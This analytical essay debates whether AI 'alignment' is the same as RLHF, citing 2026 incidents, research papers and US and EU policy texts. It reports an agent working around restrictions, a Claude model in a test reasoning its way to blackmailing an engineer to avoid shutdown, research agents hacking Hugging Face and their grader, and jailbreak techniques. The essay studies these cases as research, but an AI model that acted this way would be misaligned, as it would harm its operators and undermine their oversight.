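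Anthropic called most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. These cases count more clearly against intent alignment, because a restriction is good evidence of what the operator wants. *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (Trent, 2026) argues instead that a "rogue or misaligned" agent does exactly what people told it or allowed it to do, like a satellite navigation system that sends a driver through a park to save time. This explanation fits the false tip well, but it fits persistence only if "allowed" means that nothing physically stopped the agent.

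OpenAI's vocabulary was more visible in coverage of its own incidents. In September it announced a system for reporting them, and *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) put the term in quotation marks. When the Associated Press later mentioned OpenAI's six new cases, it used the phrase "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. At the end of the month Newsroom America reported, from an OpenAI statement, that "misaligned research models" had broken into Hugging Face. By then "misaligned" could describe software that had breached another company's systems, a very different problem from a chatbot that gives unhelpful answers.

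Other writers used the incidents to revive older meanings. In August, *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate* (Jucan, 2026) told readers of the Romanian site HotNews that a problem theorised decades ago had become real, and referred back to King Midas and Norbert Wiener. In December, Live Science used the same myth to introduce a book extract, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), which describes a "catastrophic misalignment" between people's prompts and an AI that pursues them ruthlessly. This places the misalignment in the instructions people give, whereas RLHF takes place before a user types anything.

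The broadest use of "alignment" comes from the political left. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), Nick Couldry argues that talk of models running out of control points to the growth of computing power that serves only profit, a problem that large technology companies find harder to admit. Couldry is criticizing the companies' goals, so a model that did everything its makers wanted would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

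One 2026 report is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment is a training stage. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was "deceptive and otherwise misaligned". Stuart Russell responded, "I think it's about time." A model that close to release had presumably been through post-training, so some university slides would label it an "aligned model".

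## Whether the narrow meaning is a mistake

If alignment and RLHF were the same thing, no model could be misaligned once it had been through RLHF. Few companies or reporters can literally believe the two are the same, since they regularly call finished models misaligned. The looser claim that RLHF would be enough to align a model if developers did it well is easier to hold.

The argument against both claims has three premises:

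- Alignment requires a system to keep to the aims people intended in situations that its training did not cover, and to go on doing so once its overseers can no longer check its work.
- RLHF rewards outputs that raters approve of.
- A system can win approval without keeping to the intended aims.

If these claims are true, RLHF is neither the same as alignment nor enough to guarantee it. One possible case in which what people approve of differs from what they intend would show that the two terms mean different things. Showing that RLHF falls short in practice also requires evidence that such cases occur and that better RLHF cannot prevent them.

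### Is the standard for alignment too high?

A defender of the narrow meaning could reject this account of alignment. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and the operator of a chatbot mostly wants it to follow instructions. InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3. On this view, RLHF achieved alignment for that kind of product, and supervising machines more capable than their supervisors is a separate problem for later.

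Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, gives this view some support. He defines the problem by behaviour alone, which avoids the question of whether a language model can have values. A chatbot's behaviour consists of language, so the norms it needs are norms of speech, such as cooperation, civility and honesty. A "minimalist" set that most people could accept would be enough, and nobody would have to find the best possible values first. Anthropic's three adjectives are such a set. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similarly modest standard, "robust reasonable compliance", and denies that alignment is about loving humanity.

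This minimalist standard does not require perfect values, but it does require a chatbot to be "robust", meaning that it behaves well even in situations its developers did not foresee. Millière concludes that existing methods fail even this standard because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. For example, after a few English sentences with French translations, a model will translate the next one. A hostile user can exploit the same ability to teach the model, within the prompt, to do what its fine-tuning discouraged. Millière thinks developers cannot remove this weakness without severely damaging the ability.

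Attackers can also set a chatbot's norms against each other, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a test of its helpfulness. According to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning on preferences does little to prevent this, because it teaches habits that resemble people's moral rules of thumb and fail in unusual cases. The paper cites evidence that RLHF mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, which should make the defence easy to get round.

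Following instructions is also different from doing what the operator wants. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning in one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and it had read emails showing that Kyle, who was about to wipe it, was having an affair. It reasoned that it could not serve those interests after a shutdown, and decided to use the affair against him. The model was pursuing its stated goal in a way that hardly any operator would have wanted.

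A defender can still drop the clause about overseers who can no longer check the work, at least for an ordinary chatbot. The argument then depends only on new situations and is only slightly weaker. But someone who uses "alignment" for the problem of superintelligent machines needs the clause, because it describes the whole difficulty as they see it.

### Can raters approve of the right things?

The premise that RLHF rewards approval is almost true by definition, since the reward model learns to predict raters' choices. But developers decide who the raters are, what instructions they get and what tools they can use. They could ask raters to judge an action by its likely consequences, and give them an AI assistant that looks for errors. If the raters judged well enough, their approval would match what people intend, and the premise would no longer be an objection to RLHF.

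*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's problems into "tractable" ones, which better RLHF could solve, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. It classes tired, biased or malicious raters as a tractable problem, along with raters who cannot see everything that matters. In one experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by watching flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, which looked the same to the raters as reaching for the object.

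Casper and colleagues considered it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work poorly even with full information and plenty of time. They cite a study in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. An AI assistant might catch more of them, but someone would then have to establish that the assistant is aligned.

They admit that the line between the two classes is blurry, and it depends partly on what counts as RLHF. A training process in which AI systems do most of the judging might be considered improved RLHF or a replacement for it. As a defender counts more methods as RLHF, the claim that RLHF could be enough becomes more plausible but less informative about the procedure behind ChatGPT.

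Comparisons also discard information, even when raters are careful, because they record which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. The rater will therefore choose A over B 60% of the time. Under the formula for training a reward model, A's reward ends up about 0.41 above B's, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6, and the assistant learns to give answers of type A. Yet B would be worth 4 on average even if the overlooked cases counted for nothing.

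### When approval and intention come apart

Raters tend to reward an answer that sounds confident, whether or not it is right, so training a model on their choices encourages it to sound confident even when it is wrong. Casper and colleagues listed this among the fundamental problems in 2023. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the same complaint, saying that RLHF rewards "superficial formatting, perceived confidence, and evaluator biases". It adds that models that have to deceive in order to survive will want to throw off such alignment as soon as they can. This much stronger claim assumes that models care about surviving, which raters' mistakes cannot show.

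What raters approve of can also differ from what developers intend even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose that throughout training, telling the truth also pleased the person watching. A model that had learned to tell the truth and one that had learned to please the watcher would earn identical rewards, and they would behave differently only when the two aims conflicted. Casper and colleagues call this policy misgeneralisation and note that it can happen even if every reward in training was correct.

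The best reply is that this has not happened on the scale the older arguments suggested. Before large language models, nobody could write down a formula for something like happiness, and programs trained on simpler formulas often satisfied them in absurd ways. Developers can now describe what they want in ordinary English, and models usually interpret requests as the user meant them, including in countless conversations that no rater saw. Because they learned from human writing, the aims they pick up may be recognisably human by default. If so, the success of RLHF is evidence that the harder problem is easier than people feared.

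This is a serious argument about how often approval and intention differ, though the premise is only that they can. It also depends on how far good behaviour extends beyond training conditions, which researchers have since tested.

### How fragile the result is

Emergent misalignment is the clearest sign that a model's good behaviour can be fragile. In the original experiment, researchers took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it only on insecure code. The resulting model told some users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Other teams have since produced the same effect with bad advice, training that rewarded cheating, and even data in which each example looks harmless on its own.

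In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets under uniform conditions. They tested the 104 resulting models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more of it is only doing what it was trained to do. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

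Their score shows how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20% of cases before the fine-tuning and 60% after it, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the lowest scores. Developers may have become better at making models stable, but Qwen's score may also be low because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture than it did in the other models. Ministral also lost ability, which may explain part of its score. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

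The harmful data made these models misaligned, so the results do not show that RLHF does. They do show that alignment training does not determine how a model will behave after a little more training on something else. They also show that a short test can miss the harm from that further training. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but the longer test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

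### What chat training did not teach Claude

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. They considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Almost all the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was RLHF on ordinary conversations without software tools. This had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could send emails and run commands. When acting as an agent, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test if the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its good behaviour were tied to the Claude character.

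The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a scenario gave it the chance.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Claude declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
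| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The small improvement in the second row is surprising, because the training examples closely resembled the test and Claude behaved well in every one. Choosing the examples with the RLHF reward model, which stood in for human approval, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude, had a poor sense of how to behave in such a situation.

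The advice in the last row involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma instead of Claude. Yet training on it matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and leaving out that step raised the rate to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

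The effects of fine-tuning carried over to situations very unlike its examples, so it did more than make the model polite. This supports calling post-training "alignment training". But most of these methods trained Claude to imitate text that a model had written, which is a different procedure from RLHF, so the results count against treating RLHF as the whole of alignment training.

Kutasov and colleagues also show how a low test score can mislead. After training on scenarios like those in the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In situations further from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. They warn that this sort of training can hide misalignment without removing much of it. They also say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.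 *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later documented four more failures in leading models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

RLHF can fall short of alignment and still have been worth developing. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 on these grounds. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to evaluate its actions by their expected consequences, perhaps with help from other AIs, and to train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do irreversible damage.

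Christiano thought that researchers had to build the simple version before they could work productively on these difficulties. His more ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, also train a system on expensive human judgements, so they need much of the same machinery. Few people outside the field would listen to a warning about how RLHF might fail if nobody had built it. Once it existed, researchers could study its actual failures rather than hypothetical ones.

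Critics had said that RLHF hides problems by making models look well behaved. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or have weak judges train a model and stronger judges check the result. The second approach gives a realistic picture of a system misleading its overseers. Critics also said that RLHF speeds up AI by making it profitable. Christiano guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the comments on his post, one reader estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion in extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that a chat window anyone could use had mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

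His defence of RLHF does not support equating it with alignment. He asked readers to reject "a vague association" between progress on the two, and wrote that work on RLHF needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He considered it an open empirical question whether a model would deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. Six months later, Casper and colleagues reached a compatible view. They called RLHF useful but recommended several different safeguards, in the hope that they would not all fail in the same way. Both the inventor and the critics treated RLHF as a tool, and they disagreed mainly about how far it could develop.

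### Critics of the word itself

Some writers object to the word "alignment" itself, though for different reasons. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in October 2023, Jessica Dai blames commercial incentives. She argues that companies' alignment research often turns into "product development in disguise", though they say they are working to prevent a catastrophe. In her view, "helpful, honest and harmless" describes a chatbot people would buy, and she calls focus groups the original RLHF. She also thinks these methods produce a chatbot that "sounds good" rather than one that is good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they offered "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and frustrated by their parents' expectations.

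Jessica Dai finds it too convenient that the main lines of alignment research also improve products. The overlap is a reason for suspicion, but the same work can both align a model and improve a product, since customers would not want an agent that blackmails its operator. Her objection is stronger for failures that customers cannot see or do not mind, such as stereotypes or flattering answers.

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) borrows a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier is a word without a fixed meaning that people with different aims can all support, as voters who want opposite things might all support "change". For Laclau, this vagueness serves power, because one group can define the word its own way while everyone appears to agree. Hardly anybody objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but training needs data,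 and somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as aligned and who may interpret the instructions.

Kirk and colleagues want researchers to state whether they ask raters which answer is better overall or ask about named traits such as honesty. They also want researchers to state whether they define those terms in detailed guidelines or let raters interpret them. Anthropic's 2022 assistant used named traits that raters interpreted for themselves, whereas OpenAI gave its reviewers precise rules for handling political controversy. Both companies called the result alignment, although Anthropic's procedure collected many people's opinions and OpenAI's enforced a single policy.

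The word "alignment" seems ambiguous rather than meaningless. Researchers' early definitions disagreed about whose aims a system should serve, but none counted a system as aligned merely because it pleased its raters. Equating the word with RLHF could therefore be an error, which would be impossible if the word had no correct meaning.

Grietzer (2024), drawing on writings by TJ Jha, a colleague at the AI Objectives Institute, argues that there is no single alignment problem to define. People use the name for at least six:

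- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- getting AI to solve problems as its user or designer specified them
- protecting people's ability to run their own lives
- teaching AI agents what humans value
- making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society

RLHF mostly helps models solve problems as specified. Many mainstream researchers count any progress on this as alignment work, while people worried about an AI takeover dismiss it as "safety-washed capabilities research". Grietzer thinks each side should say how it believes reliability at tasks relates to preventing a takeover, which both can avoid doing because they share the word "alignment".

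Grietzer, however, mainly criticises a wide meaning of alignment. He objects to an approach associated with Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which holds that an AI is safe if it has learned human values and a threat if it has not. People treat their friends well without knowing everything those friends value, so an AI may not need to learn everyone's values. Learning them may also not be enough, since an AI could understand human values perfectly and not care about them. Returning to the older definition would therefore not satisfy him.

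Grietzer also disagrees with *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* about whether choosing goals is separate from making a system pursue them. The essay compares choosing goals to choosing a car's destination, and making a system pursue them to building its engine. It argues that researchers neglect the choice of goals because progress on the other task is easier to publish. Grietzer doubts that the two tasks are so independent, because a training method may convey some values much more easily than others. RLHF partly supports his doubt, since it conveys whatever a rater can recognise in a short comparison.

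David Krueger accepts that alignment is a real problem with a reasonably clear core, and objects to what people have attached to it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* he separates "getting LLMs to do what we want" from getting them to want to do it. In his account, mainstream researchers stretched the word to cover any improvement in what models do. Krueger lists five resulting confusions:

- taking a model that seems aligned for one that somebody has shown to be aligned
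- calling models "aligned" without saying how aligned, or how much would be enough
- treating a tool that behaves as intended like an agent that people could safely put in charge
- assuming that present methods will work on superintelligent systems
- assuming that a technical solution would be enough to prevent a catastrophe

Equating alignment with RLHF encourages all five of these, because people can then take a completed procedure as evidence of success. Krueger observes that each one makes the situation look better than it is. The stretched meaning can also make the situation look worse, because a lack of skill can be mistaken for bad aims.

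## Effects on politics, law and policy

People who resent a chatbot for refusing their requests or lecturing them may turn against alignment research as a whole if they hear that "alignment" made it behave this way. Christiano warned of this in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Christiano's warning and Casper's reply

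In the post, Christiano used "alignment" to mean intent alignment, with a system's designer as the operator. His main reason for working on it was the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at 10–20%. ChatGPT could not cause such a catastrophe, but he considered it misaligned because it often made up facts and defended them when users objected. He was glad for researchers to test alignment techniques on such systems, but he worried that companies would use the techniques to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive" chatbots and present them as alignment's main successes. People who found these chatbots frustrating might then conclude that alignment just meant making AI inoffensive.

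Christiano distinguished the ability to control a model's behavior from the choice of how it should behave. If researchers solved alignment, one developer could build a model that wrote sexual content or gave opinions on politics, and another could build one that did neither. Customers would pick the one they liked, and legislators would decide what to forbid. As an alignment researcher, he took no side in those decisions. But he wanted to persuade the public that nobody should release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he feared that "a vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies" would make this harder.

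One reader commented that alignment had already turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics", and asked whether anyone still cared about existential risk. Christiano answered that most people in the field cared more about long-term risks, and that even the work on ChatGPT had more to do with honesty and helpfulness than with political correctness. Another reader wanted OpenAI to tell users prominently that it had aligned ChatGPT to raters of its own choosing, so that frustrated users could blame OpenAI instead of the whole idea of steering a model.

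Clearer terminology would not satisfy everyone. One commenter accepted Christiano's definition but still thought people might reasonably distrust alignment. If only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, the commenter argued, a technique that makes a model do what its designer wants could give those companies unprecedented influence over culture, especially if they all taught their models the same ideology. Christiano expected competition, the law and political pressure to limit that influence. He thought people who feared the effects of AI should oppose its development rather than hope that nobody could control it.

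Stephen Casper, later the lead author of the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, agreed with the warning but thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that more of the backlash came from people worried about extinction neglecting or dismissing those who worked on present problems, such as biased software, self-driving cars and AI weapons. He argued that these problems matter in themselves, that solving them would produce tools and laws useful for later dangers, and that the two groups should be allies.

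That phrase overstates his evidence, which came from conversations over a few months with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the engineers who build AI see many campaigners against bias as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so researchers worried about extinction should keep their distance from those campaigners. Christiano and Casper were also talking about different critics. Users who resent refusals want fewer restrictions on chatbots, while people who work on bias often want more, so a company could easily annoy both groups.

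### Hartford's "uncensored" models

A reader of Christiano's post said that many users were angry when Stability AI retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures with the sexual content removed, and that they began to think they had to train their own models. The reader knew of one person who had bought a powerful machine just to do this, and had heard rumours of a second.

Eric Hartford released several language models in 2023 that refuse far fewer requests than ChatGPT, and defended releasing them in *Uncensored Models*. He explained that most open chatbots at the time had "some sort of embedded alignment" because their developers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. In one of his examples, a user pretending to be a spy asks for help hiding the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the model declines to take part in espionage.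 Hartford also thought that ChatGPT had passed on American popular culture and a progressive political bias to these models.

Hartford used "alignment" to mean the refusals and opinions a model had learned, whatever the method, so "RLHF" could not replace the word in this account. The open models had learned their refusals by imitating written answers, which is supervised fine-tuning, and Stability AI had changed its training data. The backlash that Christiano feared could therefore arise if people equated alignment with this kind of chatbot behavior, even if they did not equate it with RLHF.

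Hartford gave four reasons for wanting models without this kind of alignment:

- Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve a model that suits them, and OpenAI has no special claim to the correct values.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it.
- A model that runs on someone's own computer should obey its owner, as a toaster or a car does.
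- Anyone who wants to add values of their own choosing needs to start from a model that has none built in.

The argument from ownership is a call for intent alignment, with the user as the operator. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, a model that understands its owner's harmless request but refuses it is less aligned with that owner than one that complies. Hartford therefore wanted more alignment in Christiano's sense, although he wanted less of what companies called alignment.

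Hartford did not reject the companies' version altogether. He called OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and thought that a public chatbot should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. He proposed "composable alignment", which different groups could build for themselves. The post does not mention catastrophic risk, so it shows someone using the word as Christiano feared, but not the hostility to extinction research that was supposed to follow. The weaker part of Hartford's case is his comparison with knives and lighters, whose owners are responsible for how they use them. Holding owners responsible settles whom to blame after a harm, but that helps little if the harm is very large.

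### The order against "woke AI"

Elon Musk was complaining about "training AI to be woke" by the end of 2022. The complaint became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on the AI the government buys. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

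The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) does not use the words "align" or "alignment", or mention RLHF or fine-tuning. It targets "ideological biases or social agendas" that developers have built into models, above all diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and another that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The word "existential" occurs once, for the threat that DEI supposedly poses to "reliable AI".

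The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to deliberately encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump did not apply these rules to private sales, on the grounds that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market.

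There is no reason to expect a base model trained on the internet to be neutral, so a developer who wants to comply will probably have to steer it. The order therefore changes what companies should steer their models toward but doesn't remove the need for steering, a distinction Christiano drew in 2022. It also lets companies meet part of the second principle by disclosing a model's "specifications", among other documents. A published standard such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution seems to qualify.

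The word does appear in the instructions for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued that December. In a footnote, Vought exempts agencies from the new rules when they use free open-source models, but tells them to check "the alignment of such models with" the two principles. Here "alignment" means conformity in the everyday sense, as in aligning a budget with a plan, and the document does not discuss alignment research.

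Vought's instructions show what an agency will look at. It has to ask every seller of a language model for:

- a policy on acceptable use
- summaries of the model, the system or its data, which often include the training process, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency that wants more can ask how pretraining and post-training affected a model's accuracy, what its filters block, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. It can also request scores for helpfulness and honesty, and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic's researchers defined an aligned assistant in 2021 as helpful, honest and harmless, but the list of what an agency can request does not include harmlessness.

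A model could do well on all of this and still get around a restriction while working as an agent, as Claude did on real websites in 2026. The agency might learn of that danger from the developer's summary of known risks, but Vought's list does not direct anyone to test for it. He did not write the list for that purpose, and federal agencies have other rules on AI risk. An article on the legal site Lawfare criticises the instructions by their own standards, because sellers evaluate themselves. Its claim that existing contracts get a "free pass" is too strong, since Vought told agencies to add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, and to do so before using any option to extend one.

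### How much of the warning came true

Christiano's warning describes a chain of events, and the evidence is much better for the early links than for the later ones.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies present well-behaved chatbots as aligned | OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement; Anthropic's three criteria | Documented |
| Some people resent how these chatbots behave | Hartford; users of Stable Diffusion; Trump | Documented |
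| They call the behaviour "alignment" | Hartford; a reader of Christiano's post | Documented for individuals |
| They reject alignment itself | Hartford still wants it, in other hands | Weak |
| Work to prevent a catastrophe suffers | None of these cases | Inferred |

The order is evidence for the second link only. It attacks the practice without using the word "alignment", so the complaint would probably have reached the White House even if OpenAI had called InstructGPT "more obedient" instead of "more aligned". Commentators made the connection, as Carvao did in an opinion piece on the dispute. A reader who saw the word there could well conclude that Trump had banned alignment, but it would take a survey to find out whether many did.

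### Official definitions

Officials also define "alignment", and a definition can influence what they check. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office has a lexicon of AI terms that cites sources as recent as January 2024. For generative AI, it defines alignment as a "measure" of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. The office took this definition from a list of keywords for BIG-bench, a large set of language-model tests to which Google researchers invited contributions, and people who build tests naturally think of alignment as something they can score.

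The lexicon classes alignment under ethics and governance and RLHF under learning methods, and neither entry mentions the other. The RLHF entry cites Huyen's 2023 guide, a blog post for engineers that became a Pentagon source within about a year. The guide explains RLHF without using the word "alignment", so the office had to find its definition of that term elsewhere. The RLHF entry also credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's model over InstructGPT. It wrongly says that InstructGPT had only supervised fine-tuning, but InstructGPT was the model that made RLHF famous.

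The lexicon's separate entry on the "alignment problem" cites Brian Christian's book but narrows his broad problem to a situation in which an AI's responses do not match people's "moral or aesthetic preferences". Under a literal reading of this definition, an ugly picture is an alignment problem, but an agent that quietly disobeys an order may not be if everyone likes its written responses.

An official who relied on these entries would compare a model's outputs with what people say they prefer, but would have no reason to ask whose preferences count or whether the model behaves differently when it is not being monitored. The definition also covers only generative AI, which leaves out many systems that a defence ministry would worry about, such as software that identifies targets. Rigorous testing and assurance throughout a system's life do appear in the same lexicon, but under "reliable".

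Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. This use of "alignment" refers to the wider problem and is close to Christiano's concern with motive. The recital lists harmful bias and discrimination as a separate danger, so a European regulator has less reason than a reader of the Pentagon's lexicon to confuse alignment with inoffensive answers. But a recital only explains a law's purpose and imposes no duties, and this one doesn't specify whose intent matters or how to measure a model's agreement with it.

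The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for some thirty governments, addresses the first of those gaps. The glossary of its January 2025 edition defines alignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. "Tendency" is a stricter standard than "measure", because a model can score well on a test and still tend to misbehave elsewhere.

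| Text | What "alignment" refers to | Closest use | What an official would check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon lexicon | A measured match between outputs and preferences | Between tool and wider-problem | Test scores and user preferences | Hidden aims; new situations |
| AI Act, recital 110 | A question of control | Wider-problem | Whether people can direct the model | Whose intent counts |
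| International AI Safety Report | A tendency to act as people intend or value | Wider-problem | Behaviour across many settings | Which group should prevail in a conflict |
| Vought's instructions | Conformity with two principles | None of the four | Accuracy and political bias | Misbehaviour by agents |

None of these texts treats alignment and RLHF as the same thing. An official could still mistake a good score for proof that a model is aligned, and the Pentagon's wording makes this mistake more likely than the other texts do. No public record shows an official approving or rejecting a system because of one of these definitions, so their effect on decisions is unknown.

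### Six weeks or many years

By late 2026 alignment had become a reason to delay training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) picks out two developments that changed Amodei's mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

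Amodei thought the 2023 proposal to pause AI came too early, because models could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He said that studying their alignment had felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. RLHF was working well on the chatbots of 2023, but researchers did not have a model capable of the failures they feared, so his remark would make little sense if alignment meant RLHF.

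On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models, and wanted time to better protect the model's weights (its parameters) and improve "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no incident had prompted this.

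If alignment were only a stage after pretraining, Anthropic could have started pretraining on schedule and worked on alignment in the meantime. The delay makes more sense if developers need to attend to alignment from the start, or if a model could be dangerous before post-training ends. In his sentence about the delay, Amodei does not say which he meant or define the higher standard, so outsiders cannot tell from it what Anthropic expects to have achieved by January.

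In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something seems wrong. RLHF could belong only to the first of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the essay's five principles for legislation:

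- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- pacing the most advanced development in general

The evaluators provide a form of assurance. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball takes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. An official who thought of alignment as a finished training step would see little need for anyone to check from inside.

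Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, which Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, raises a related objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. Amodei seems to think that the right choices could make the risks very small without much international agreement. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, and they think it will take many years of slower development.

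The length of the delay matters because the United States could lose its lead over China, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay fits within that lead but a delay of many years does not, so Lifland's group wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both sides use "alignment" to mean much more than RLHF, and they would still disagree even if they agreed on a definition, because they dispute how hard the problem is. However, a reader who thought of alignment as a routine stage of training would consider six weeks ample time and dismiss a delay of many years as absurd.

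Other critics were more concerned with who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Better intent alignment would not ease this worry or Couldry's about capitalism.

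News coverage put the argument in plainer terms. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, uses the word "guardrails" where a specialist might have written about alignment or assurance.

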